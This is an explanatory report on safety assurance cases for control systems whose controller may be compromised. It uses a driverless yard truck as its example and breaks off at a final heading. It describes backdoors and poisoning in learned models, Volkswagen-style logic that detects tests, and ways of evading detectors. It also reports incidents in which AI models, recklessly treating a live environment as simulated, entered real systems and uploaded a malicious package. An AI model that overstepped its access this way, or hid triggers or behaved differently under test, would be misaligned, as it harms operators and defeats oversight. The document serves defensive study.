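# Assurance cases for safety-critical systems whose controller may be compromised

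## What is an assurance case, and what changes if the controller may be hostile?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) says the argument has to show that the system will operate as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". Military systems, offshore oil, railways and nuclear power all require explicit safety cases, according to *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013).

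Traditional safety cases cover parts that wear out and people who make mistakes, but they usually include little about someone deliberately taking over the system. This omission matters most when an attacker controls the component that steers the vehicle or runs the plant.

### The control loop and its vocabulary

NIST, the US standards agency, describes how such systems work in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Sensors measure a physical property and send the readings to a controller. The controller compares them with a target and works out commands, which actuators such as valves, switches and motors carry out. The physical thing being controlled, such as a vehicle, a reactor or a machine, is called the plant. The sensors then measure the plant's new condition, which closes the loop.

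A boiler that heats a building might have a main controller and a cut-out. The controller is the complex component that normally determines what the system does. It reads the steam pressure and opens or closes a fuel valve. The cut-out is a small device, with its own pressure sensor and valve, that shuts off the fuel if the pressure gets too high. It is a safety monitor, a simpler component that checks the system's state or commands and intervenes before a limit is broken. Each occasion when a safeguard like this has to act is called a demand.

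The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. For the boiler, that state is a pressure greater than its shell can hold. A broken sensor is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself, and under the handbook's method analysts should describe hazards without referring to their causes.

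The other three words form a chain. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives what became their standard definitions. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is a departure from correct service. If a programmer gets a unit conversion wrong for one type of sensor, the mistake is a fault, and it stays dormant until somebody fits that sensor. Then the controller's memory holds a wrong pressure (an error), and the burner stays lit when it should go out (a failure).

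A failure does not always create a hazard. A controller that puts the burner out for no reason has failed, and the building gets cold, but nobody is in danger. Hazards can also arise when every component works as specified. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) attributes many failures of complex systems to unanticipated interactions among such components.

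### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that someone puts forward for others to accept. Evidence, such as test results, design analysis and field records, ultimately supports the claim. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016), in *Security-Informed Safety*, add that in engineering it should be explicit. Top-level claims such as "the boiler is safe" are too vague to test directly, so whoever writes the case breaks them into subclaims narrow enough for evidence to settle.

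A very small case for the boiler, with invented figures, might run as follows.

1. **Claim.** The pressure will pass 10 bar, the limit of the shell, no more than once in 1,000 years on average.
2. **Argument.** The pressure can pass 10 bar only if the controller loses control of it and the cut-out then fails to act, so the rate is the controller's failure rate multiplied by the cut-out's chance of failing on a demand.
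3. **Subclaim and evidence.** The controller loses control of the pressure at most once in ten years, going by the records of identical boilers.
4. **Subclaim and evidence.** The cut-out fails on at most one demand in 100, going by tests that imitate real use.
5. **Assumptions.** The controller and the cut-out fail for separate reasons, and future conditions will resemble those in the records and the tests.

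The arithmetic is 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000 per year. Real cases are huge by comparison, but they have the same parts.

According to *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017), two graphical notations are in common use. Goal Structuring Notation, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, draws claims as rectangles, reasoning steps as parallelograms, items of evidence as circles, and assumptions as ovals marked "A". The SCSC defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Claims-Arguments-Evidence has symbols for the three elements in its name, and treats an assumption as a claim that the author asserts without justification. The choice between the notations matters little. The SCSC standard warns that using the notation does not establish that the argument is true, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025)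 notes that engineers sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

That habit feeds confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes, which Rushby regards as the main objection to assurance cases. Rushby's remedy is to have several reviewers with different points of view search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the case. For example, line 4 has a defeater if its tests used an older version of the cut-out's software than the one in the boiler room. A defeater can be answered by repairing the case or by showing that the doubt is unfounded, and Rushby would keep a record of both the defeater and the answer.

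### What an adversary does to the assumptions

A capable attacker is a defeater for lines 3, 4 and 5 together.

Line 3 treats the controller's failures as accidents that occur at a steady rate. Suppose the controller loses control only when two readings reach it in an unusual order, which happens by chance once in ten years. Somebody who knows this and can influence the readings can make it happen at will. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, the attacker supplies the input that activates a dormant fault. Their classification also includes malicious faults, such as harmful logic that a developer plants before delivery, and they write that dependability researchers had come to see their restriction to nonmalicious faults as covering "only a part of the problem". The chain from fault to failure therefore still applies when there is an attacker, but the past frequency of failures can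 no longer be used to infer their future frequency.

The multiplication in line 2 is even harder to justify, because it assumes that the safeguards fail for separate reasons. If one maintenance laptop configures both the controller and the cut-out, whoever controls the laptop may be able to disable both. In such an attack, the cut-out's chance of failing is close to 1 instead of 1/100, so only the rarity of attacks keeps the pressure down. Engineers call a single fault or attack that defeats several safeguards together a common cause. Even without a shared tool, an attacker inside the controller could wait until the cut-out is out of service.

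Real attackers have coordinated failures that would rarely coincide by chance. Netkachova and Bloomfield describe the attack of 23 December 2015 on Ukrainian electricity distribution companies, which disconnected 30 substations and cut off 80,000 customers. The attackers used malware, intervened directly in the control systems, and launched a denial-of-service attack on the phones. A reliability engineer who assumed that phone and substation outages were independent would have estimated a very low probability of both happening on the same evening.

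An attacker undermines test results for a related reason. Bloomfield and Rushby write that a failure rate from testing is valid only if the tests are drawn at random from the conditions of real use and the future resembles the past. They list security exposure among the effects that an analyst has to rule out before assuming that it will. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, and the most useful ones are those that a tester would almost never draw because they almost never occur in normal use.

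The hazards in the case stay the same even if the controller is hostile, because they are described without their causes. The shell still bursts at the same pressure, whoever or whatever raised it. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud make the same point about safety cases in general. They add that the judgement of how likely each hazard is to end in an accident may change, because the analyst can no longer assume what they call a "benevolent threat model".

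### Security-informed safety

Safety and security developed as separate disciplines with their own standards, regulators and habits. Netkachova and Bloomfield describe safety as protecting the environment from the system, and security as protecting the system from the environment. A hostile controller removes this distinction in practice, because someone in the environment acts on the system to make it act on the environment.

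Bloomfield and colleagues took the phrase "if it's not secure, it's not safe" from an argument stakeholders were beginning to make. They write that safety systems consist of commodity equipment that communicates over standard protocols, and that the "air gap" supposed to separate them from other networks is often a myth. Such a system is open to attack, so its safety depends on its security. Engineers used to assume that safety systems were immune to malware because their hardware and software were unusual, or that the air gap put them out of reach.

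They then worked out how this changes an existing safety case. Their example is an outline case, written as claims, arguments and evidence, for a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump. For each claim, they asked how security might affect it, looked for security measures that could support it if it was affected, and considered how those measures would affect the design. They revised one box, "Consider all (benign) events", to cover malicious events too. The table gives the main changes.

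| Claim in the original case | What security adds |
|---|---|
| The device delivers its service | A description of the likely attackers and their resources; claims that the device keeps secrets and does not help anyone attack it or others |
| It will go on doing so | Detection of and response to malicious events; allowance for attackers who improve while protections weaken, which may shorten the equipment's working life |
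| The configuration is right | No new claim, but more independent checking and tighter access to the configuration tools |
| The supply chain delivers a device equivalent to the evaluated one | No new wording, but much closer scrutiny |
| The safety properties hold | Security properties beside them, and a design in which the two do not conflict |
| Vulnerabilities and hazards have been dealt with | Threats across the whole life cycle, including tools that insert malicious code and the deliberate non-reporting of findings |

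The difference in the last row has the widest effect. In an ordinary case, evidence can be weak, out of date or about the wrong thing. When the controller may be hostile, evidence may also be deliberately falsified, so an assessor has to ask who produced each item and who could have altered it. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest mapping claims and evidence to the organisations responsible for them.

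They conclude that a significant portion of such a case has to address security explicitly, and that the design itself will sometimes have to change. Their example is only a skeleton of a case, and when they wrote they were still applying the method to a realistic system. It is good evidence about where security enters a safety case, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone can complete the revised case to a regulator's satisfaction. They expected difficulty in showing that the security risks are as low as reasonably practicable, which is a standard British test.

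The idea has since become government advice in Britain. The National Protective Security Authority repeats the slogan on its guidance page *Security-informed safety*, last updated in January 2023, and calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it leaves out the impact of security.

Taken literally, however, the slogan is too strict, because a large controller may be impossible in practice to prove secure, especially if it learned its behaviour from examples. Bloomfield and Rushby think that machine learning cannot at present be understood well enough for full assurance. They would give the learned component little or no credit in the case and guard it with simpler, better understood components. Security is then required mainly of the trusted base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the safety claim to hold once the main controller is given no credit. The controller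 itself can be insecure, provided that the trusted base is secure and sufficient.

### A driverless truck in a freight yard

A driverless truck that moves trailers around a fenced freight yard is a convenient test of this approach. Its main controller is a learned system that chooses the route, speed and steering. A separate safety monitor has its own scanner to measure the distance to whatever is ahead, and its own brake line, so it can stop the truck without relying on the controller. The hazard is that the truck gets too close to a person or object to stop in time.

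The fence makes the monitor easier to build. Bloomfield and Rushby note that on a public road it is difficult to build a monitor that does not itself rely on machine learning to perceive other vehicles. In a yard where it is acceptable for the truck to stop for any object, the monitor does not have to distinguish a person from a pallet.

Three figures describe the truck:

- It accelerates at up to 2 m/s².
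- It brakes at no less than 3 m/s².
- The monitor takes 0.25 s to act.

Each figure is the pessimistic end of a range, as an argument about a hostile controller requires. If the controller commands full power just as the monitor detects a danger, the truck gains at most 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 m/s before the brakes take hold, then loses at least 3 m/s every second.

The controller counts as compromised if it can issue any command and report any value its connections allow, at the times worst for safety. This definition applies whether an insider, a supplier or an outside attacker is responsible.

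Standing still is the truck's safe state, a condition it can stay in without causing harm. Not every system has such a convenient safe state. Netkachova and Bloomfield observe that many railway and power systems stop when something goes wrong, and that this makes denial-of-service attacks relatively easy. Similarly, an attacker who controls the truck's main controller can keep the truck parked all day, which loses the yard money but doesn't violate the safety claim.

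## Who could compromise a controller, and what could they do with it?

The definition of a compromised controller doesn't cover how the attacker got in, but the rest of the safety case must, because the attacker's route largely determines what else they can reach. A stranger who breaks into the truck's main controller over the yard's network may have no path to the safety monitor, but the mechanic who services both components has one, and the company that built them may have one too.

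An assurance case about a hostile controller has to separate insiders, suppliers and outsiders who attack a system in service, and general classifications of faults are too coarse for this. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of resilience in computer-controlled physical systems, sorts disturbances by origin, by the system layer where they first appear, and by effect. Its list of effects is useful because it includes wrong timing as well as wrong values. An attacker who delays a correct brake command by half a second can cause a collision without falsifying anything. But the survey gives every deliberate attack the same origin, "adversarial", whoever carried it out.

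### Insiders

Operators, engineers and contractors already have passwords, configuration tools and a working knowledge of the plant, which an outsider would need to obtain. Insiders can choose when to act, and they sometimes keep their access after leaving the job.

*Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (Abrams and Weiss, 2008) reconstructs the classic case, an attack on the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia. Vitek Boden had worked for the contractor that installed radio-controlled equipment at the council's 142 sewage pumping stations. He resigned and then failed to get a job with the council. Between February and April 2000, he sent radio commands to the stations at least 46 times. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, and about 800,000 litres of raw sewage flowed into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

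Abrams and Weiss point out that Boden was an insider who had never been an employee of the organisation he attacked. A list of the council's own staff would therefore have missed him. The problems at first looked like faults in a new installation, and engineers had to rule those out before they concluded that somebody was interfering.

The alarms travelled over the same radio system as the pump commands, so the access that let Boden stop a pump also let him keep the alarm from reaching the central computer. An insider's access depends on how the organisation divides its work. A dispatcher in the freight yard can send the truck to the wrong bay but has no key to the monitor's cabinet. A technician who loads the controller's software, calibrates the monitor's scanner and signs off the brake inspection could defeat every safeguard on the vehicle. If the yard gives those jobs to different people,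 they would have to conspire to carry out the same attack.

### Suppliers

A supplier can compromise a controller before delivery. Anyone who makes a component or writes a software library or update can add logic that stays inactive until a chosen condition occurs, and the buyer's staff then install it. The attacker doesn't have to visit the site or be connected to the system when the logic takes effect. The manufacturer of the whole machine has the widest reach, since it usually holds the design documents, controls the updates and often wants the maintenance contract too.

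A dispute over Polish trains concerns this last position. In 2022 several Impuls trains built by the manufacturer Newag would not move after an independent workshop, SPS, had serviced them. SPS hired three security researchers, Kowalczyk, Stępniewicz and Bazański, who extracted the software from the trains' control computers and found conditions that would immobilise a train. They presented their findings in the talk *Breaking "DRM" in Polish Trains* (2023). Some versions of the software compared the train's satellite position with the coordinates of workshops belonging to Newag's competitors. An affected train appeared ready to drive, but its motors received no power.

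Newag denies putting such locks in its software. The company called the allegations slander by a competitor, suggested that somebody else could have altered the code, and later sued the workshop and the researchers. The researchers' detailed technical findings are stronger evidence of what the code did than of who wrote it. A safety assessor can learn from the case without knowing who wrote the code, because if the locks were there, somebody with access to the software put them there without the operator's knowledge.

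The reported locks only kept trains stationary, which is a safe state for most trains. Someone in the same position could instead have changed how a train brakes.

A supplier could compromise any component that contains its products. If the yard buys its controller and monitor from one company, or if the two share a library, a single malicious change can affect both. The company may also have run the brake tests that produced the figure of 3 m/s², in which case part of the evidence comes from a possible attacker.

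When the controller is a learned system, its training data is another component that comes from outside. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) poisoned the training set of a network that recognises American traffic signs by adding pictures of stop signs that carried a small sticker and were labelled as speed limit signs. The network then read ordinary signs correctly, so routine testing did not reveal the problem, but it misread stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs. After the researchers retrained the network on Swedish signs, the sticker still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average.

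An attacker may need to supply very little data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in language models. Roughly the same number worked for models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones were trained on far more clean text. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the figure does not apply to a network that drives a truck. But the result weakens the argument that one contributor's share of the data is too small to matter.

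Poisoned data can affect any component trained on it. In the yard, that includes the main controller. It would also include a monitor that recognised people using a network trained on the same pictures. The truck's monitor instead measures distance with a scanner and uses no trained components, so this attack cannot affect it.

### Attacks on systems in service

An outside attacker starts with access only to what the system exposes to a network, which is less than an insider or a supplier has. The opportunity to attack lasts as long as the equipment does, often well after its maker stops fixing the software. Events in 2026 show both preparation for such attacks and their results.

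*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes the preparation, in a warning that the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA issued in August. A PLC, or programmable logic controller, is a small, rugged computer that runs an industrial control loop. Attackers were looking for Siemens PLCs they could reach from the internet, and were using AI to write scripts to exploit known weaknesses. They disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring software. The scripts could read and change a PLC's memory, its configuration and the program it runs, a degree of access that comes close to the definition of a compromised controller.

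The agencies include Siemens's F-series safety controllers among the targets. Many plants use these devices as safety monitors, and the TRITON malware reached another maker's safety controllers in 2017. The agencies warn that tampering with interlocks or emergency shutdown systems could injure staff. They add that owners who give contractors remote access may not realise that their controllers are exposed, so an outsider can gain a contractor's access.

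All of this is evidence of access and probable intent. The agencies judge that the attackers were studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University also describes reconnaissance and testing, but no confirmed destruction. The agencies do not name a culprit in their main text. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) mentions suspected Iranian attacks on American water systems in the same context, but the magazine made that connection itself.

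On the night of 11 October, attackers caused damage by remotely starting the defrost function of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*). According to *France : plusieurs centaines de supermarchés touchés par une cyberattaque* (Xinhua, 2026), which relays French television reports, the attackers forced the function to run continuously with a target temperature of 50 °C, and losses could reach several million euros. The Paris prosecutor's office later counted around 700 victims.

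A second wave followed on 2 November. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) lists more than 50 affected stores in Belgium and others in Sweden, Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. A store manager in southern Sweden said staff could not change the temperatures while hot air blew into the freezers. The Danish manufacturer Danfoss confirmed in writing that the November incidents involved its products (B.T., *Danfoss er igen ramt i cyberangreb*, 2026). Equipment from other makers was also affected. By early November, nobody had identified the attackers or established whether the same people carried out both waves.

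Defrosting is a normal function, so a rule that blocked only unknown commands would have let it through. Central management makes the damage worse, because whoever controls the central manager can warm every cabinet in the shop at once. Food & Drink Business describes one such product, the Danfoss AK-SM 800A, as a manager that coordinates the refrigeration controllers throughout an installation.

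Staff may not be able to trust the display either. Researchers at the security company Claroty had earlier shown that a compromised Danfoss controller could switch off the cooling and keep reporting normal temperatures. According to Cooling Post, they also found a hidden login mechanism that an outsider could abuse, and the manufacturer responded with new software. Martin notes that nobody knows whether the October attackers used these weaknesses.

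The attack on French supermarket refrigerators probably did not require sophisticated methods. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, ruled out a sophisticated attack and pointed to elementary failings, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés*. Analysts cited in *Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français*, an article on Developpez.com, had counted more than 1,300 control panels in France that anybody could reach over the internet, 85% of them running outdated software with known flaws. The article also mentions small fires, which are unconfirmed. If they did occur, the attack did more than spoil food and was a safety incident in the ordinary sense.

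The usual advice is to take controllers off the internet and put any remote access behind a virtual private network (VPN). CISA's *Danfoss AK-SM 8xxA Series*, a notice about weaknesses in one line of controllers, cautions that a VPN is "only as secure as the connected devices". An attacker who takes over a technician's laptop can connect through the VPN with the technician's permissions.

Better defences raise the cost of an attack, but by less than they once did. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports testing two OpenAI models on a simulated company network that it had hardened and left without a deliberate way in. Both models took over the network without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models had their safeguards switched off, faced no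 active defenders, and had some extra starting access because of a set-up error. Even so, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

A safety case therefore has little reason to assume that an attacker lacks the skill or money to reach the truck's main controller. The result is less informative about the monitor, because an attack on a company network relies on connections between computers, and a monitor with no network connection can't be attacked that way.

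### Controllers that overstep their limits with no attacker

Some AI systems have broken into other people's computers without anyone trying to misuse them. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 and analysed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its Claude models were taking part in cybersecurity tests, and their instructions described the environment as a simulation. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they entered real outside systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents.

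A network trained only to steer trailers around a yard is unlikely to try to access other computers. The incidents matter more for a truck controlled by a general-purpose model with access to software tools. The definition of a compromised controller also covers such a model, and a limit that holds against an intelligent attacker should also hold against a reckless model with the same connections. However, the yard can no longer rely on the argument that nobody would bother to attack it.

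### From unsafe commands to a threat model

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. *Systems Thinking for Safety and Security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) proposed starting from the losses that the owner wants to prevent. A threat model can also start from known attacks, but a list of them is never complete and goes out of date. The paper's method, STPA-Sec, extends the hazard analysis in the *STPA Handbook* to deliberate causes. For the truck, it works as follows.

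1. **Losses and hazards.** The loss is an injury to somebody in the yard, and the hazard is a truck too close to stop in time.
2. **Control structure.** The analyst draws every component and person that gives commands, with the commands going down and the information coming back. The drawing includes the dispatcher, the main controller, the monitor, the motor and brakes, and also the technicians and suppliers who can change any of them.
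3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst looks for circumstances in which it leads to the hazard.
4. **Scenarios.** The analyst works out how each unsafe action could come about, through accident or intent, and why a safe command might not take effect.

The handbook distinguishes four ways a command can be unsafe, and all four could occur with the truck. The controller may fail to brake as the truck approaches a parked trailer. It may apply power while somebody stands in front. It may give the right command at the wrong time, such as pulling away before a worker has finished disconnecting the trailer. Or it may release the brakes too soon, so that the truck rolls.

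Like the hazard, these descriptions mention no attacker, so the analyst doesn't have to guess what an intruder would want. The third step gives the commands that matter, and the fourth gives the conditions an attacker would have to bring about.

Suppose a worker is standing 6 m in front of the stationary truck when the controller commands full power. At 2 m/s² the truck covers ½ × 2 × t² = t² metres in t seconds, so without a safeguard it reaches the worker after √6 ≈ 2.4 seconds, at about 4.9 m/s (18 km/h). The attacker needs command of the motor and has to know when the worker is there, which the truck's own cameras show. It would help to send the dispatcher a false "parked" message, so that the dispatcher sends the worker over. A dispatcher watching a screen has very little time to respond, so the defence depends on the monitor's scanner and brake line, and the attacker must not be able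 to influence either.

When the analyst has done the same for every unsafe action, the entries make up the threat model. The middle column of the table gives these entries for the supermarket attacks, as far as the public facts allow.

| | Supermarket refrigeration, 2026 | The truck's main controller |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker commands | Defrosting and the target temperature, up to 50 °C | Power, steering and the controller's own brake commands, in any order and at full strength; messages to the dispatcher |
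| What the attacker can falsify | The displayed temperature, going by Claroty's demonstration; no report that it happened | Position, speed, camera images, logs, self-test results and the "parked" message |
| What the attacker knows | At least how to reach the controllers and use the defrost function | The full design of the truck and monitor, including the 0.25 s delay; the maintenance schedule; whatever the cameras show |
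| How long the attacker has | Long enough to spoil the stock before technicians intervened | Months in which to wait; about 2.4 s to cover 6 m from a standstill |
| What the attacker cannot touch | Unclear; store staff had no working override in at least one shop | The monitor's scanner, software, settings and brake line; the physical limits of the motor and brakes |

The entry for knowledge is deliberately pessimistic. A manufacturer knows the design, a technician has the manual, and an outsider may steal both. A monitor that works only while its thresholds are secret would fail against the people best placed to attack it.

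False information from the controller doesn't affect a monitor that uses none of the controller's information, but it can still mislead people. The Stuxnet worm showed operators of an Iranian enrichment plant normal readings while it damaged their centrifuges. Similarly, if a yard's procedures rely on the truck's "parked" message, a false message could lead a worker to walk into the truck's path. A light driven by the monitor's own measurement of speed would be a better signal.

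The last row needs the most scrutiny because it contains everything the safety claim will depend on. The acceleration limit of 2 m/s² belongs there if the size of the motor sets it. If it is a software setting that the controller can change, the truck may accelerate harder, and every distance calculated from the figure will be too short. A hostile controller could also drag the brakes until they overheat, so the braking figure of 3 m/s² has to be what hot, worn brakes can deliver with a full load.

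Each route into the controller could undermine a different part of this row. An insider could use the keys and calibration tools they hold, a supplier could use shared parts and updates, and an outsider could use connections that somebody forgot or added later. The Anthropic models got out because of a connection that they had been told in their instructions did not exist. For the truck, an entry such as "no connection between controller and monitor" needs an inspection of the actual wiring by somebody who could not have altered it.

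Every threat model has to exclude some attacks, so the last row cannot be empty. Somebody with a spanner and ten minutes alone with the truck can disable both sets of brakes, and no arrangement of controllers will prevent it. The yard has to guard against that person by other means, such as locked compartments and a brake test before each shift, and the case has to state the exclusion. Designers may be tempted to exclude whatever the design cannot handle. A reviewer can check for this by taking each person who has access to the truck, from the dispatcher to the manufacturer's update team, and asking which assumptions in the last row that person could make false alone.

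## Can testing or inspection show that the controller is sound?

If the yard could show that nobody had tampered with the truck's main controller, it would have much less need to plan for a compromised one. Engineers usually gain confidence in a machine by running it many times and counting the failures.

### What a clean test record proves

If the truck fails on any one trip with an unknown probability p, the chance that it completes n test trips without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians reject any value of p that makes this chance smaller than 5%, because a clean record would then be surprising. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean trips, the yard can claim with 95% confidence that the truck fails on fewer than one trip in 1,000.

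Even if the trips are a random sample of real use and somebody judges each outcome correctly, testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that a claim of one failure in a billion hours, the level expected for catastrophic failures in airliners, would take about 115,000 years of testing to support. Engineers therefore add evidence about the design. If analysis has made them 95% confident that the system contains no faults, then after n hours without a failure they can justifiably expect about 10n more. That confidence must cover planted faults as well as accidental ones.

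Suppose someone has planted logic in the controller that commands full power when a message contains one particular 32-bit number. There are about 4.3 billion (2³²) such numbers, so a million tests with random numbers have about a 0.02% chance of including the right one. A 95% chance would take about 13 billion tests, or about 400 years at one test per second.

The 3/n rule correctly puts the failure rate for random messages below three in a million after a million clean tests, and the true rate is far lower. Neither figure applies to messages an attacker chooses. Anyone who knows the number can send it while a worker is standing in front of the truck, and the truck will fail every time.

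Testers can improve on random inputs by using tools that search the code for values the program treats specially. These tools work well when the program checks for such a value with a simple comparison, but an attacker can use standard cryptography to keep the value itself out of the code.

### The Volkswagen emissions case

Hidden logic can also do the reverse and behave well only during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine controllers did this for years.

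The first evidence came from road tests. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them around California. In the laboratory, two of the cars emitted about half the legal limit of nitrogen oxides or less. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car stayed at or below the limit on most routes, so road driving alone did not explain the gap. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high emitters as Volkswagens.

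The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen in September 2015. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 vehicles sold in the United States had the software, and Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty to three felonies.

Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, worked out how the controller detected a test. Official emissions tests take place on rollers and follow a published speed profile, so that all manufacturers are tested in the same way. The controller stored curves of distance against time that matched these profiles. If temperatures and air pressure were in the expected range when the engine started, it treated the drive as a test and kept emissions low. Once the car's distance over time no longer matched any stored curve, the controller switched to its dirtier settings. Some later versions also checked the steering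 wheel, which hardly turns on rollers.

The researchers found strong evidence that the supplier, Bosch, had written the code and that Volkswagen had enabled it. They then built a tool to search other copies of the controller software for the same logic. It analysed 924 copies, averaging less than two minutes each, and found a potential cheating function in 406 of them. Inspection can therefore be fast and effective once somebody knows what to look for. But the tool searched for stored curves, so it could not detect a second, timer-based device that the team had found by hand in a Fiat.

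If the yard tests the truck every Monday by pushing a dummy into the same lane, a controller with a clock and a position sensor can detect the test. As with the road measurements, the yard can use its own instruments and test unannounced, which makes the tests much harder to detect. But the road measurements exposed the Volkswagens because the cars broke the limit in ordinary driving, day after day. A controller that waits for a single trigger behaves properly in ordinary use as well, so there is no difference between its behaviour there and in tests to measure.

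### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly find

A learned controller is harder to inspect than an engine controller, because its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights that nobody wrote by hand. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can in some cases hide a backdoor in the weights so that no feasible inspection will find it. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get whatever decision it wants by slightly altering any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. For the truck, the equivalent would be a slight change in the camera input.

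Their first construction works on any model, but assumes that the buyer can only submit inputs and look at outputs. The trainer adds a component that overrides the model whenever part of the input is a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of the key can produce. No efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse). A buyer who can examine the model's internals may still notice the added component.

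The second construction's backdoor stays undetectable even if the buyer has every weight and all the training data. The trainer runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with its random numbers. To distinguish these from untampered random numbers, the buyer would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. The proof does not cover the deep networks that might steer a truck, because training adjusts their initial random weights many times.

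If the theorem's assumptions are right, no efficient inspection can certify every clean network and reject every backdoored one. The theorem does not show that any particular controller has a backdoor, or that all backdoors are undetectable.

An attacker who can only contribute training data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers triggers that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. For the attack to work, the model has to learn the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs during training. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by running the same training. This is reassuring about outside data contributors, but much less so about a supplier, who may control the random numbers or write the weights directly. The defender also needs examples of the trigger,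 which the yard is unlikely to have before the first attack.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some methods remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares them to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for some inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute (x + u) + (y − u). The program receives random-looking numbers, so an error planted at x and y has little effect. The user repeats this with different values of u and takes the most common answer.

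A similar method works for a model if the correct output is close to a linear function of the input. The defender picks random points on a line through the input of interest, queries the model at those points, and extrapolates from the results to the input of interest. The attacker can corrupt the output at that input but not at most of the random points, because the model would then fail an ordinary accuracy test. The paper extends the method to polynomials and to a class of functions that includes small decision trees.

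The method requires the correct answers to have this simple structure, whatever the model looks like inside. Nobody has shown that the correct steering command, as a function of the camera image, is close to having this structure. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

### Detectors for models that drive robots

Other researchers try to catch a backdoor as it activates. *TMT* (2026) describes a detector for models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. The detector learns what the model's internal signals look like in normal runs and raises an alarm when they deviate. The researchers tested it in simulation against three published attacks, on tasks from the detector's training and on new ones.

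| Attack | Effect on the robot | Triggered runs caught, new tasks (false alarms) | Triggered runs caught, familiar tasks (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Disrupts the task | 100% (0.6%) | 100% (1.6%) |
| GoBA | Pursues the attacker's goal instead | 83% (8.6%) | 95% (0.6%) |
| DropVLA | Opens the gripper | 74% (0%) | 100% (1.3%) |

Most of the ten rival detectors did far worse on new tasks. TrustVLA, another 2026 method designed for such models, caught every BadVLA run but only 18% of GoBA runs, with false alarms in half of the normal runs. On a real robot arm, TMT caught every triggered run without a false alarm, but so did a much simpler method.

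A truck that moves trailers around one yard has few tasks, so the last column is the fairer comparison, and its figures are good. At 200 moves a day, a false-alarm rate of 1.3% would stop the truck two or three times a day, which a yard might accept. But none of the three attacks was designed to evade this detector, and an attacker who knows which detector the yard uses can look for an attack that evades it. An alarm may also come too late. In the gripper attack on new tasks, the first alarm came on average nearly six decisions after the trigger, and each decision covers a series of movements. The detector also relies on the model's internal signals, which an attacker who controls the computer could falsify.

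### What builds, reviews, proofs and attestation establish

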